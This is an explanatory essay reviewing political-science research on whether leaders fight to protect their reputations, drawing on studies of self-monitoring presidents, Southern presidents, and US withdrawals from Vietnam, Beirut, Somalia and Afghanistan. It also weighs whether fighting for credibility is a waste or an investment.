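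She expects self-monitoring to matter more for doves, who doubt that military force works, than for hawks, who think it usually does and will often fight for other reasons. A dove who is a high self-monitor may try other means first but still fight to avoid looking weak. A hawk who is a low self-monitor will fight for something valuable but sees little point in fighting over appearances. A review in Inside Story notes the odd implication that such a dove may be more willing to fight than such a hawk.

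In surveys reported in the chapter *Microfoundations*, Yarhi-Milo and Joshua Kertzer tested this on 2,000 American adults recruited online and a representative sample of Israeli Jews. When doves were reminded that the international community was watching a hypothetical crisis, the high self-monitors among them were significantly more willing to fight than the low self-monitors. Self-monitoring made little difference among hawks. The results in the two countries were almost identical, and since the respondents had no voters to please, domestic politics can't explain their answers. But Michael Poznansky, one of the book's reviewers, pointed out that the surveys didn't vary what was at stake. Under Yarhi-Milo's theory, self-monitoring should also make a difference among hawks when the stakes are low.

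### Measuring presidents

Yarhi-Milo could not give presidents a personality test, so she asked 68 historians to answer the standard questions for the president each had studied. She told them to think of him as he was before he was first elected, and she worded the instructions to avoid reminding them of his later conflicts. The historians still knew how each presidency had turned out, and this may have influenced some of their answers.

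Kennedy, Lyndon Johnson, Reagan and Clinton scored as high self-monitors, and Ford, Carter and George H. W. Bush as low ones. Truman, Eisenhower, Nixon and George W. Bush fell into neither group. *Self-Monitoring, US Presidents, and International Crises*, the statistical chapter, relates these scores to militarized disputes, in which a government threatens, displays or uses force. High self-monitors took part in and started nearly twice as many disputes as low self-monitors, even after Yarhi-Milo controlled for domestic and international conditions. She tried the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, in place of self-monitoring, and none had the same effect.

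Eleven presidents is a very small sample for a statistical study. The data also don't record how much was at stake in each dispute, so they can't show whether high self-monitors fought over things of little value, which is the behavior the theory most needs to explain.

### Carter, Reagan and Clinton

To see how presidents reasoned, Yarhi-Milo followed three of them through crises in which she judged that no major American interest was at stake.

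Yarhi-Milo's example of a low self-monitoring dove is Jimmy Carter. When Soviet and Cuban forces helped Ethiopia fight Somalia in 1977–78, his national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, argued that American credibility was at risk. Carter sided with his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, who did not want to fight for reputation. Rachel Whitlark, another reviewer, thinks a simpler explanation is that Carter cared most about an arms control treaty with Moscow and didn't want to endanger it. Carter took a harder line after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. Yarhi-Milo says he did so without accepting Brzezinski's argument about reputation, while Whitlark says he had come to see a threat to American interests, an explanation that requires no theory about his personality.

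Ronald Reagan, a high self-monitoring hawk, increased aid to the Afghans fighting the Soviet army. His administration wrote in official papers about rebuilding American credibility, but Whitlark notes that he would also have sent the aid if he had only wanted to beat the Soviet Union.

Bill Clinton was the high self-monitoring dove. In October 1993 a hostile crowd in Haiti, then under military rule, turned back an American ship carrying troops on a training mission. Clinton spent most of a year on sanctions and talks before he ordered an invasion, and the generals agreed to leave just before it began. Yarhi-Milo's theory predicts such a delay for a leader of this type. But Clinton had other reasons to act, including the Haitian refugees heading for Florida.

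Whitlark thought the best evidence in the book came from the presidents' advisers. Two advisers to the same president face the same crisis, so the situation can't explain their disagreement. Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, whom Yarhi-Milo classifies as a low self-monitoring hawk, urged restraint in Lebanon and Grenada because nothing vital was at stake. George Shultz, the secretary of state, was a high self-monitor with views of the Soviet Union much like Reagan's, and he wanted to show resolve. Reagan generally agreed with Shultz, until it became clear that Congress would not let him keep American troops in Lebanon. This contrast fits the theory well, though a defense secretary may also be more cautious because he is responsible for the troops' lives.

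### Southern presidents

About a third of American presidents grew up in the South, which psychologists describe as having a "culture of honor" because Southern men react more aggressively to insults. In *Honor and War*, Dafoe and Caughey (2016) compared these presidents with the others to test whether a concern for reputation changes how a country fights. Since all of them led the same country, lasting features of the United States could not explain any differences between the two groups.

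*Resolve, Reputation, and War* (Dafoe 2012), an earlier version of the research, sets out the model behind it. A leader who cares more about reputation loses more by backing down after a dispute has become militarized. Suppose two leaders each claim a border post worth 10, and each would lose 18 on average by fighting for it, counting the risk of losing the post anyway. Before any troops move, both would rather give up the post. Once troops have moved, backing down would also hurt their reputations, a further loss of 5 for the first leader and 20 for the second. The first still concedes, because he would lose 15 by conceding and 18 by fighting, but the second fights because he would lose 30 by conceding.

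The model predicts that once a dispute is militarized, the second leader will use force more often and hold out longer, and that more people will die. He should also win more often, because his opponents will give up more often. The model doesn't predict that he will get into more disputes, since he has good reason to avoid any that he isn't prepared to see through, and rivals who know what he is like may avoid provoking him.

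The published study covers 36 presidents, 11 of them Southern, and 215 disputes between the United States and one other country from 1816 to 2010, according to ScienceBlog's *U.S. presidents from the South more likely to use force*. Disputes under Southern presidents were twice as likely to involve the use of force as those under other presidents, lasted twice as long on average, and were three times as likely to end in an American victory.

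The United States lost only four of the 192 disputes in the 2012 version, one of them under a Southerner. Southern presidents' higher rate of victory therefore comes from more clear wins and fewer draws, not from avoiding defeats. Dafoe did not test the prediction about deaths in this version because the American data were too sparse.

### Could it be chance?

Dafoe and Caughey used a permutation test to find out how easily chance could produce such differences. A computer labeled eleven presidents "Southern" at random, compared their disputes with those of the other presidents, and repeated this many times. If a Southern upbringing makes no difference, the real labels should give a result much like the random ones. All of a president's disputes received the same label, because ten disputes under one president provide much less evidence about Southerners than one dispute under each of ten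 presidents.

Caughey, Dafoe and Seawright (2017) describe a way to test several predictions together. It measures how often random labels fit the whole predicted pattern as well as the real labels do. In the 2012 version, which tested force, length and outcome, random labels did so about 3% of the time.

Southerners might also have happened to govern in more violent periods. To check, Dafoe and Caughey matched each Southern president with a non-Southerner who had taken office in similar conditions, such as the country's power at the time and how recently it had fought a war. Some versions of the analysis also matched presidents on party, time in office, recessions and military service. Good matches were scarce, and in the version with the most controls, the eleven Southerners had only seven different matches. Martin Van Buren was the match for three of them, and Franklin Roosevelt was the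 match for Clinton.

Dafoe reports 96 versions of the test, with different matches, samples and definitions of a Southerner. In the median version, random labels produced a result as strong as the real ones did about 7% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff. The results were stronger for disputes with only one opponent, which fit the model best. Together, the tests make pure luck an unlikely explanation but don't rule it out.

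### Kennedy and Johnson

Every set of pairs that Dafoe lists matches Lyndon Johnson, a Southerner from Texas, with John F. Kennedy of Massachusetts. Both were Democrats, and Johnson inherited Kennedy's Cold War problems and most of his senior advisers. Johnson became president because Kennedy was assassinated, not through an election fought over foreign policy.

Chicago Policy Review's *Lyndon B. Johnson and John F. Kennedy* summarizes Dafoe and Caughey's contrast between the two presidents. Kennedy avoided war with the Soviet Union over its missiles in Cuba and chose not to fight the communists in Laos. Johnson favored a tougher line on Cuba, sent troops into the Dominican Republic's civil war and committed an army to Vietnam. He argued for standing up to the Soviet Union by recalling that in his Texas boyhood, the only thing to do with a rattlesnake was "take a stick and chop its head off".

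The contrast is less clear in Vietnam. According to University of Virginia Press' *The War Bells Have Rung*, Kennedy greatly expanded military aid, sent more advisers and secretly let Americans take part in combat. He died before South Vietnam came close to collapse, so he never faced the choice Johnson did in 1965. Fredrik Logevall thinks Kennedy would not have escalated as Johnson did, partly because he didn't see the war as a test of his manliness. But men raised outside the American South also found the argument from credibility persuasive. McGeorge Bundy and Robert McNamara, who both pressed Johnson to escalate, came from Boston and California.

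Southern senators fit the model better than these two presidents. Many of them were wary of entering Vietnam because they expected the United States would be unable to leave. Richard Russell of Georgia warned that "once you've committed the flag", there was no turning back. After the war began, Southern leaders in Congress became the firmest opponents of withdrawal.

### What else comes with being Southern?

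Southern presidents differed from others in more than their attachment to honor. Dafoe considered whether racism had made them readier to fight, but non-white opponents were slightly more common under non-Southerners. Matching presidents by party didn't change the pattern. Both groups entered about 1.6 disputes a year, whereas Southerners should have entered more if they simply liked fighting.

That equal rate is also some evidence against selection, the possibility that the two groups were fighting over different kinds of disputes. It isn't proof, since Southerners could have had the same number of disputes but chosen ones that were easier to win. Dafoe mentions a more awkward result in a footnote. In a 2008 working paper, Joshi looked only at disputes in which another country had targeted the United States, because he considered these the insults. He found no sign that Southern presidents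 responded with greater hostility, even though honor should matter most in those cases.

Comparing the two lines of research raises a further problem. The table sorts the presidents that both of them cover.

| | High self-monitor | Not clearly either | Low self-monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Southern | Johnson, Clinton | G. W. Bush | Carter |
| Not Southern | Kennedy, Reagan | Truman, Eisenhower, Nixon | Ford, G. H. W. Bush |

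Carter, a Georgian, is Yarhi-Milo's main example of a president who would not fight for face. Kennedy is a high self-monitor in her study, but the study of Southern presidents uses him as its example of a restrained Northerner. The two groups thought to care most about reputation also behaved differently. High self-monitors entered far more disputes than low self-monitors, while Southerners entered no more than other presidents. Yarhi-Milo checked whether Southern culture could explain her results and reports that it could not.

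High self-monitors may look for chances to appear strong, while people raised to value honor may avoid quarrels but refuse to back out once they are in one. That would reconcile the findings, but neither study was designed to test it. In the exchange that Colgan and colleagues published, Kenneth Schultz complained that research on leaders now offers too many explanations. Johnson may have escalated in Vietnam because he was a Southerner or because he was a high self-monitor. Other studies would attribute the escalation to his belief that most threats come from foreign aggression, or to the fact that he had served in the military but seen little combat.

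### New leaders

In August 1981, seven months after taking office, Reagan fired more than 11,000 striking air traffic controllers. *Domestic Sources of International Reputation* recounts that his national security adviser called this Reagan's "first foreign policy decision". An aide to the Speaker of the House reported that Soviet officials were impressed. If foreign governments judge leaders as well as countries, a new leader has the most to gain from such a display, because others know little about him and he has years ahead in which to benefit. In the chain-store model, an ordinary defender likewise has more reason to fight when many challengers remain.

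Dafoe tested this on leaders around the world by comparing each one's early disputes with his later ones. Personality and upbringing can't explain differences between the same leader's early and later disputes, so this design avoids the main weakness of the research on presidents. The table gives his estimates of what changes over ten years in office.

| Outcome | Estimated change after ten more years in office |
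|---|---|
| Chance of using force in a dispute | down 4.5 percentage points, from about 45% |
| Length of a dispute | about 12% shorter |
| Deaths in a dispute | about 10% fewer |
| Chance of victory | down 1 point, from about 10% |
| Chance of breaking an alliance commitment | up 2.5 points, from about 1% |

Older governments have shorter and less deadly disputes, which growing experience could explain. But they also win less often, and experienced leaders should win more often. The estimates were mostly larger for leaders who came to power after the age of 50, which suggests that having less time left to use a reputation matters more than having already established one.

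The evidence that leaders use force less the longer they hold power is fairly strong, but the evidence that they also win less often is weak. Among leaders who held power for twelve years or less, victories became more common with time, the opposite of what Dafoe predicted. The effects were clearer in autocracies, where a single leader has more control over whether the country fights. In democracies, only the decline in the use of force was statistically significant. Even if the worldwide estimate applied to an American president, eight years in office would lower his chance of using force in a dispute by less than four percentage points.

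## Did withdrawals from Vietnam, Beirut and Somalia invite later attacks?

The officials who kept American troops in Vietnam feared that leaving would encourage attacks elsewhere. The United States eventually left, and it later withdrew from Lebanon, Somalia and Afghanistan after losing soldiers there. The events that followed these withdrawals are a partial test of that fear.

| Country | American losses | Exit |
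|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | About 58,200 deaths in the war | The last combat troops left in March 1973, and Saigon fell on 30 April 1975 |
| Lebanon | A truck bomb in Beirut killed 241 service members on 23 October 1983 | The Marines moved to ships offshore in February 1984 |
| Somalia | A battle in Mogadishu killed 18 soldiers on 3–4 October 1993 | Almost all troops left by the end of March 1994 |
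| Afghanistan | About 2,460 military deaths in 20 years, 13 of them from a bombing at Kabul airport on 26 August 2021 | The last troops left on 30 August 2021 |

The stakes in Lebanon and Somalia were small. The Marines in Beirut belonged to an international peacekeeping force, and the troops in Somalia had gone there to protect food deliveries. Even so, four days after the battle in Somalia, President Clinton sent reinforcements and set a departure date almost six months away, warning that an immediate exit would make it "open season on Americans".

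### Cause or excuse?

An enemy who attacks after a withdrawal will often mention it. The withdrawal may have persuaded him to attack, or he may have decided for other reasons and be using it to convince his followers that they can win. Three questions help to separate these possibilities:

- What was he planning before the withdrawal?
- What did he say about it in private, where he had no followers to encourage?
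- What did others do who saw the same withdrawal?

A withdrawal can also help an attacker without changing anyone's opinion of American resolve, because it removes the troops who were in his way.

### After the fall of Saigon

The American departure gave North Vietnam an opportunity to take the South, which it had wanted to do for two decades. In June 1973 Congress banned further US military operations in Indochina. American Legion (2016) quotes the northern general Van Tien Dung, who wrote that falling American aid had cut the South's firepower by nearly 60%. Hanoi still checked whether the Americans would return. Its troops overran the province of Phuoc Long in January 1975, and when no American bombers came, its leaders went ahead with the final offensive. They did learn from American inaction, but the lesson was about whether the United States would keep its promise in that same war,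 and the congressional ban also suggested it would not.

Communists also took power in Cambodia and Laos in 1975. President Johnson had expected them to reach Singapore, but Thailand, Malaysia, Singapore and Indonesia did not become communist. By 1979 communist states were fighting one another, with Vietnam occupying Cambodia and China attacking Vietnam.

The American defeat in Vietnam may have emboldened North Korea's Kim Il Sung. He visited Beijing in April 1975, shortly before Saigon fell, and said that in a war Korea would lose only the line dividing the country and would gain reunification. China did not encourage him, American troops were still in South Korea, and he did not attack.

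Many Americans linked the fall of Saigon to Soviet advances elsewhere. Alexander Haig, later Reagan's first secretary of state, said that "America is no longer the America it was" and attributed this largely to Vietnam, according to the Virginia Quarterly Review. *Soviet Involvement in the Third World*, a US Army study by Dunn, lists Angola and Ethiopia among the places where pro-Soviet governments took over.

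A 1974 revolution in Portugal created the opportunity in Angola by ending Portugal's African empire. According to GeoHistory's *The Soviet Union in Angola*, Moscow had already built friendly relations in Angola, Ethiopia and Mozambique by the early 1970s. The historian Piero Gleijeses, working from Cuban archives, found that Fidel Castro sent combat troops to Angola on his own initiative in November 1975, after South Africa invaded. The Soviet Union also lost influence in the 1970s, when Egypt and Somalia broke with it.

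Vietnam did affect Angola in one way, since Congress cut off covert aid to the anti-Soviet side there largely because members feared another Vietnam. Ravenal (1975), writing soon after Saigon fell, thought fears of falling dominoes might contain some truth, partly because of how the defeat would affect American policy-making. If the war had made Americans less willing to intervene, a rival could learn this from the debates in Congress without having to infer it from the retreat.

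### What Soviet leaders concluded

If American officials' fears about credibility were right, each American setback should have led Soviet observers to expect less resistance in places such as Western Europe and Japan. In *Peripheral Visions* (1994), the political scientist Ted Hopf looked for such inferences in several hundred speeches and articles by Soviet leaders and specialists. His cases include American setbacks in Vietnam, Angola, Ethiopia, Afghanistan, Iran and Nicaragua, and Soviet setbacks in Ghana, the Middle East and Grenada.

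Hopf found little sign that withdrawals invited later attacks. After Vietnam, Soviet leaders wrote mostly about the prospects for détente, the easing of tension with the West. According to Mercer, whom Appel quotes, Hopf also found that Soviet officials were surprised that Americans would sacrifice so much for something so marginal to their interests. Soviet leaders learned little from successful uses of force either. Hopf judged that the American invasion of Grenada in 1983 was enough to deter but was unnecessary and worse than other methods.

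His sources are mostly public, which is a weakness because a Soviet leader who thought the Americans had lost their nerve might have kept quiet to protect détente. But Moscow also wanted to encourage its allies in the Third World, and telling them that America was weak would have helped.

Later evidence is mixed. Odd Arne Westad, a historian who used Soviet party archives, describes officials growing more confident about intervening in the Third World during the 1970s, partly because of the communist victory in Vietnam. But Georgi Mirski, a Soviet specialist on the Third World, recalls in *Soviet-American Relations in the Third World* that Soviet rulers were always apprehensive about the growth of American power and watched every American move. These accounts are compatible with Hopf's if Soviet leaders expected less American resistance in places like Angola but not in Europe.

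### Saddam Hussein and Kuwait

On 25 July 1990, eight days before Iraq invaded Kuwait, Saddam told the American ambassador, April Glaspie: "Yours is a society which cannot accept 10,000 dead in one battle." The New York Times published the remark in *Excerpts From Iraqi Document on Meeting with U.S. Envoy* (1990), a transcript that came from Iraqi officials. The State Department declined to comment on the transcript's accuracy.

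Saddam mentioned neither Vietnam nor Beirut in that passage, though the line looks like a lesson from one of them. He said he based his view on geography and the nature of American society. He was arguing that American troops could not have stopped Iran from overrunning the Gulf in the 1980s, so Washington owed Iraq some gratitude for stopping it.

He had also cited Beirut before the invasion. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016), in *What American Credibility Myth?*, quote him telling Arab leaders in Amman in February 1990 that the United States "departed Lebanon immediately when some marines were killed".

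Saddam's reasons for invading Kuwait had little to do with Lebanon. In the transcript he complains that the war with Iran left Iraq $40 billion in debt, that Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates were deliberately pushing down the price of oil, and that Kuwait had taken Iraqi land. Oil had at one point fallen to $12 a barrel, and he called the resulting loss of $6 billion to $7 billion in revenue a disaster. Honor may also have played a part. Chamblee54's *April Glaspie Meets Saddam Hussein* (2019), a blog post, quotes George Piro, the FBI agent who questioned Saddam after his capture, as saying that a crude insult to Iraqi women from Kuwait's emir "really sealed it for him".

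Recordings of Saddam's private meetings support the same conclusion. Hal Brands and David Palkki studied them and found that he had long believed Washington was plotting against him. That fear could have given him a reason to attack even if he did not think the United States was weak.

American diplomacy in July 1990 may have done more to encourage Saddam Hussein to invade Kuwait than the memory of the American withdrawal from Beirut did. April Glaspie, the American ambassador, told him that her government had "no opinion on the Arab-Arab conflicts, like your border disagreement with Kuwait". ADST's *A Bum Rap for April Glaspie* (2016) argues in her defense that she also repeated the American position that countries should settle border disputes peacefully.

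Syria backed the Marines' opponents in Beirut, so it saw the retreat firsthand. Yet in 1990 it sent troops to join the American-led coalition against Iraq.

Saddam's low opinion of American resolve probably mattered more to how he expected a war to go. In January 1991 he refused to leave Kuwait even though more than 500,000 American troops faced him. The United States attacked, although many forecasts predicted thousands of American deaths. Losing that war did not change his mind. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo report that he took comfort from the American decision not to advance to Baghdad, and later from the American withdrawal from Somalia and reluctance to risk casualties in the 1999 Kosovo war. They think these beliefs help explain why he stood firm in 2003.

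### Bin Laden on Beirut and Somalia

In August 1996, bin Laden (1996) addressed US defense secretary William Perry in *Declaration of Jihad against the Americans*. Perry had said he learned from two recent bombings in Saudi Arabia not to withdraw when terrorists attack. Bin Laden asked where this courage had been after the 1983 explosions in Beirut, and said that two explosions had driven the Americans out of Aden, in Yemen, in less than a day. He added, "Your most disgraceful case was in Somalia", where he said the deaths of a few dozen soldiers had sent a great power home in humiliation.

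He repeated the charge in May 1998, in an interview that Frontline's *Hunting bin Laden* reproduces. He said the Americans' low morale had shocked his men in Somalia, and that they had realized the American soldier was "just a paper tiger". A little over two months later, al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people.

Bin Laden was already at war with the United States before it left Somalia. His quarrel began when Saudi Arabia let in American troops in 1990. The explosions in Aden, in December 1992, were probably his own followers' work, and they were trying to kill Americans on their way to Somalia. By his own account in the 1998 interview, his men went to Somalia thinking the Americans would be as tough as the Russians and prepared for a long war. He was thus ready to fight them before he decided they were weak. (*Fatwa Issued by Osama Bin Laden*, on Encyclopedia.com,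 notes that some people dispute his claim that his fighters took part in the Mogadishu battle.)

The 1996 text is also propaganda. Milestone Documents' *Osama bin Laden* says its purpose was to persuade Muslims that the United States was their main enemy and that they had a duty to fight it. Such an appeal works better if the enemy looks beatable, so the passage on Beirut and Somalia would have been useful to bin Laden whether or not he believed it.

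Private papers suggest that bin Laden and his circle did believe the withdrawals showed American weakness. American forces in Afghanistan captured letters that al-Qaeda had sent to its men in East Africa. In one, the writer claimed that Somalia had confirmed that American power was hollow and that the United States had never recovered from Vietnam. Nelly Lahoud, who studied the papers from the house where bin Laden died in 2011, concluded that he had expected Americans to respond to the September 11 attacks by protesting in the streets, as they had over Vietnam, and demanding that their troops leave Muslim countries. She found that he had not expected an invasion.

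Many militants saw the same withdrawals but did not turn to attacking the United States. Most stayed focused on struggles at home after bin Laden's 1996 declaration, according to Milestone Documents. In 2001 the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar, and several senior al-Qaeda members opposed an attack on the United States.

The withdrawals from Beirut and Somalia very likely made bin Laden expect a quick success, which may have made his plans more ambitious, but they didn't create his wish to attack Americans.

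### Did suicide attackers learn that bombing works?

In 2003 the political scientist Robert Pape argued more broadly that suicide attacks spread because terrorists had learned that such attacks work. He collected 188 suicide attacks from 1980 to 2001 and grouped most of them into campaigns, nearly all of which aimed to force a democracy to withdraw troops from land the attackers saw as their homeland. Of the 11 campaigns that had ended, 6 were followed by significant concessions. The first of these was in Lebanon, after which American and French troops left.

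The Tamil Tigers, who were fighting for a separate state in Sri Lanka, seem to have copied the method from Beirut. In 1987 one of them drove a truck full of explosives into an army camp. But the Tigers had no quarrel with the United States and didn't attack it. They learned about a weapon, which is different from learning that a particular country gives in.

Scott Ashworth and three colleagues replied in 2008 that Pape could not show what leads groups to use suicide attacks, because he had examined only those attacks and not the occupations and rebellions that produced none. Max Abrahms disputed the idea that terrorism works. In a 2006 study of 28 groups, he found that they had achieved only 7% of their 42 policy goals, and that groups attacking mainly civilians almost never succeeded. Hezbollah, the Lebanese group usually blamed for the Beirut bombing, was one of the few successes he counted.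 His results suggest that Beirut was a poor guide for anyone planning to bomb civilians, though a group can still draw lessons from an unusual case.

If foreign troops provoke suicide attacks, as Pape argues, then keeping them in place to look resolute sustains the motive for more attacks, even if withdrawing them shows that such attacks work. Bin Laden complained far more about American troops in Saudi Arabia than he boasted about Somalia.

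In Lebanon, attacks on Americans continued after the Marines left. A suicide bomber struck the US embassy annex in September 1984, and militants kept kidnapping Americans for years. The kidnappers' main early demand was the release of 17 men jailed in Kuwait for bombings there in December 1983, before the withdrawal.

### Kabul and Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, six months after the Taliban took Kabul. In December 2021, Quincy Institute's *Our Afghanistan Exit Won't Shatter U.S. Credibility* described a "recognizable cry" in Washington that the U.S. withdrawal from Afghanistan had encouraged Russia and China. Defense Priorities' *No, Afghanistan Did Not Hurt U.S. Credibility* says some analysts, reportedly including President Biden's intelligence briefers, later thought the withdrawal had contributed to the invasion. The paper rejects that idea.

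Four days after Kabul fell, Nikolai Patrushev, the secretary of Russia's Security Council, said in a newspaper interview that America's supporters in Ukraine would meet the same fate as its Afghan allies. He may have believed this, but he also had an obvious interest in persuading Ukrainians of it.

The preparations for invading Ukraine began before the chaotic evacuation from Kabul airport in August 2021. Russia massed troops near Ukraine that spring, and in July President Vladimir Putin published an essay denying that Ukrainians were a separate people. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds, of the Royal United Services Institute in London, reported that Russia's security service enlarged its Ukraine section that month to plan an occupation. The evacuation therefore can't have been the origin of the plan, but the decision to withdraw could have been, since Washington had agreed in February 2020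 to leave Afghanistan.

There is no public record of what Putin told his advisers about Afghanistan. William Burns, then director of the CIA, told Congress in March 2022 that Putin had gone to war on four assumptions: that Ukraine was weak, that European leaders were distracted, that Russia's economy could withstand sanctions, and that its army would win quickly. Burns did not include the withdrawal from Afghanistan, but he had some reason to leave it out because he was serving the president who had ordered it.

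Responsible Statecraft (2022) asks how a small American force in Afghanistan could have prevented the invasion of Ukraine. This is a little unfair to the other side, whose argument is about what Putin concluded from the withdrawal. A stronger reply is that Russia attacked Georgia in 2008 and seized Crimea in 2014, when tens of thousands of American troops were still fighting in Afghanistan. Biden also publicly ruled out sending troops to defend Ukraine in December 2021, so Putin didn't have to guess from the withdrawal whether Americans would fight.

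Median approval of US leadership fell from 49% to 43% after the withdrawal from Afghanistan, according to Gallup's *U.S. Approval Ratings Retreat After Afghanistan Withdrawal*. But people can disapprove of a chaotic exit without expecting the United States to abandon them. In survey experiments, Americans tended to think that leaving Afghanistan would damage their country's credibility in East Asia, while South Koreans and Chinese showed no loss of belief in American commitments.

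Governments behaved much like those South Korean and Chinese respondents. A speaker in proceedings from the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) said that allies judge American commitments mainly by what US forces do in their own region. Vinjamuri notes that Australia and Britain announced a new security partnership with the United States in September 2021, and Finland and Sweden applied to join NATO the following May.

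Chinese state media took the opposite line in public. Global Times said the exit had dealt "a heavy blow" to American credibility, according to RAND's *Afghanistan Withdrawal Says Little About U.S. Commitments Elsewhere* (2021). China has not invaded Taiwan, though. The New Republic argued in 2021 that Beijing's expectations about Taiwan depend on over four decades of American policy toward the island, and that Chinese leaders could easily draw the opposite lesson from Afghanistan.

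### Losing and leaving

Observers can read the same defeat in several ways. Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Reputation and Terror* points out that Vietnam could make Americans look irresolute, stubborn enough to sacrifice lives for useless ground, or foolish enough to blunder into damaging wars. According to Hopf, Soviet officials came closer to seeing Americans as stubborn. Al-Qaeda's letter writers saw them as irresolute.

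In these cases, most of the people who concluded that Americans were weak already had a quarrel with the United States. Their belief seems to have affected how they expected a fight to go more than whether they wanted one. Such a belief can still do great harm. Saddam and bin Laden both badly underestimated how the United States would respond, and the wars that followed killed thousands of Americans and many more Iraqis and Afghans.

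A reputation for retreat may have tipped Argentina's decision to invade the Falklands in 1982. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo cite Argentina's foreign minister at the time, Nicanor Costa Méndez, who listed British retreats going back to the Suez crisis of 1956 as signs that Britain would negotiate rather than fight. Argentine leaders had hesitated to invade, so a firmer British record might have stopped them. They also had more recent evidence from the region, since Britain had announced in 1981 that it would withdraw its only naval patrol ship there.

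Even if retreats encourage some enemies, staying longer would not necessarily have helped. Reagan kept the Marines in Beirut for four months after the bombing. Yet in the 1998 interview, as translated in Middle East Forum's *Usama bin Ladin*, bin Laden cited Beirut as proof that they could run in less than twenty-four hours. Clinton kept troops in Somalia for almost six months to avoid looking weak, but bin Laden dismissed his threats as "merely a preparation for withdrawal". The Soviet Union fought in Afghanistan for nine years and lost about 15,000 soldiers before it left, and bin Laden said that war destroyed the legend of the superpowers' invincibility.

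## Is fighting for reputation a waste or an investment?

A retreat that encourages some enemies may still do less harm than the fight that would have discouraged them. By the deterrence test, fighting is worthwhile only if its cost (*c*) is less than the stake (*v*) plus the value of deterring future challenges (*d*). Political scientists disagree mostly about *d*, and a modest change in it can determine whether fighting is worthwhile.

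### A worked example

Suppose a state can keep a border post worth 5 by fighting, but would lose 30 in the fight. It expects ten later disputes and will lose 10 in each one where a rival challenges it. If it gives up the post, rivals will challenge it in half of those disputes, and it will lose 50 in total on average.

| Chance of each challenge if the state fights now | Later losses prevented (*d*) | Stake plus losses prevented | Result after paying 30 |
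|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | −25 |
| 30% | 20 | 25 | −5 |
| 25% | 25 | 30 | 0 |
| 20% | 30 | 35 | +5 |

Fighting is therefore worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a challenge by more than 25 percentage points. No leader can observe that drop, and even waiting to see all ten disputes wouldn't help him much. If the true chance after a fight was 20%, low enough to make fighting worthwhile, he would face two or fewer challenges 68% of the time. But he would also face two or fewer 38% of the time if the true chance was 30%, which is too high for fighting to be worthwhile.

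The number of later disputes matters too. If the state expected only five, the fight would have to prevent every challenge just to break even.

### The case for waste

In *Revisiting Reputation*, Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2015) review three arguments that *d* is close to zero, then try to refute them. If these arguments are right, the fight in the example results in a loss of 25.

Jonathan Mercer argues from psychology that when a state backs down, its adversary gets what it wanted and attributes the retreat to the circumstances of that crisis. Circumstances will be different next time, so the adversary has no reason to expect another retreat. Mercer thinks adversaries do attribute unwelcome firmness to a state's character, so a state can gain a reputation for resolve by fighting, although even victory doesn't guarantee one. His argument is therefore mainly against the fear of looking weak.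 Paul Huth and his co-authors found that states that had been conciliatory in one crisis did worse against the same opponent later, but they often found the same of states that had been bullies.

Daryl Press looked at cases where reputations should have been easy to find. Britain and France had repeatedly given way to Hitler in the 1930s, and the Soviet Union had made threats over Berlin during the Cold War without carrying them out. Yet Press found that Nazi and American leaders predicted what an opponent would do next by considering its power and interests, and he found no evidence that they used its record of backing down.

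If Press is right, fighting over something minor may even reduce a state's credibility by using up its weapons. Duck of Minerva's *How the Iran War harms U.S. deterrence* (2026) describes surveys from 2022–23 in which about 100 former American officials and 250 scholars ranked five ways to deter China, with 5 the most effective. The officials gave standing firm in other disputes an average of 2.9, below alliances (3.4) and conventional forces (3.3). When the question said that doing so would weaken the American forces needed against China, the average for standing firm fell to 2.4. The rankings are only opinions about what deters China, but the trade-off is real. The post cites reports that the war with Iran has depleted munitions the United States would need in a war with China.

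Shiping Tang's argument starts from the premise that no authority exists above states. A government that wrongly assumes a rival will back down may lose a war, and it can't count on anyone to rescue it. It is therefore safer to prepare for the rival to fight, however often it has retreated before. If governments were this cautious, a record of retreats would not encourage challenges. But some leaders are less cautious, as Saddam Hussein's misjudgments of the United States showed.

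### The case for investment

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo tested the critics' claims on 2,332 militarized incidents between countries from 1816 to 2001. The incidents ranged from threats to wars. For each pair of countries in each year, they checked whether one had started a dispute with the other. They counted only challenges a country received, because a government that has just backed down may pick a fight to repair its image.

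In their main tests, a country gained a bad reputation by yielding without using force and a good one by using force and achieving its full aims. They avoided outcomes that observers could read either way. Egypt lost its 1973 war with Israel militarily, for example, but showed resolve by attacking a stronger enemy. They also assumed that a reputation fades by a tenth of its original strength each year, and they controlled for military power, distance, alliances, democracy and how many disputes a country had recently been in.

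| Comparison | Difference in the chance of a new challenge |
|---|---|
| Yielded last year, against not yielding for ten years | More than twice as high |
| The same, leaving out challenges by the country it yielded to | About 60% higher |
| Yielded over territory last year, counting only new challenges over territory | More than 15 times as high |
| No military victory for ten years, against a victory last year | 50% higher |

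Yielding over other issues had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on territorial challenges. A change of leader made no measurable difference, so new leaders seem to inherit their predecessors' records.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think the critics missed these effects for two reasons. First, past conduct affects what rivals believe about a country's interests. Rivals who have seen a country back down may conclude that it cares little about such disputes, and later mention only that conclusion. Press would then count their reasoning as evidence that rivals judge a country by its interests rather than its reputation.

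Second, reputation matters most before a crisis starts. Once it begins, troop movements and negotiations provide fresher evidence of resolve. Before invading the Falklands in 1982, Argentine leaders discussed Britain's earlier retreats, but a historian who studied only the crisis that followed would find no direct sign that those retreats had mattered.

The statistics are good evidence against the claim that backing down never matters, but they don't prove that backing down causes all the extra challenges. A country in decline may yield more often and also attract more challengers, even if nobody learns from its retreats. The result for victories is weaker than the result for yielding, because it disappears without the control for how many disputes a country has recently been in.

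A doubled risk can still be small. Suppose a country would normally face one challenge every five years. If yielding doubles that risk and the effect fades over a decade, the country will face about one extra challenge in those ten years. That could be a war, but also a threat or a border violation. Preventing it might justify a small fight, but hardly one on the scale of Vietnam. Fading also changes the result of the border-post example. If the state has one dispute a year, an initial drop from 50% to 20% prevents losses of 16.5 instead of 30, and the fight produces a net loss of 8.5.

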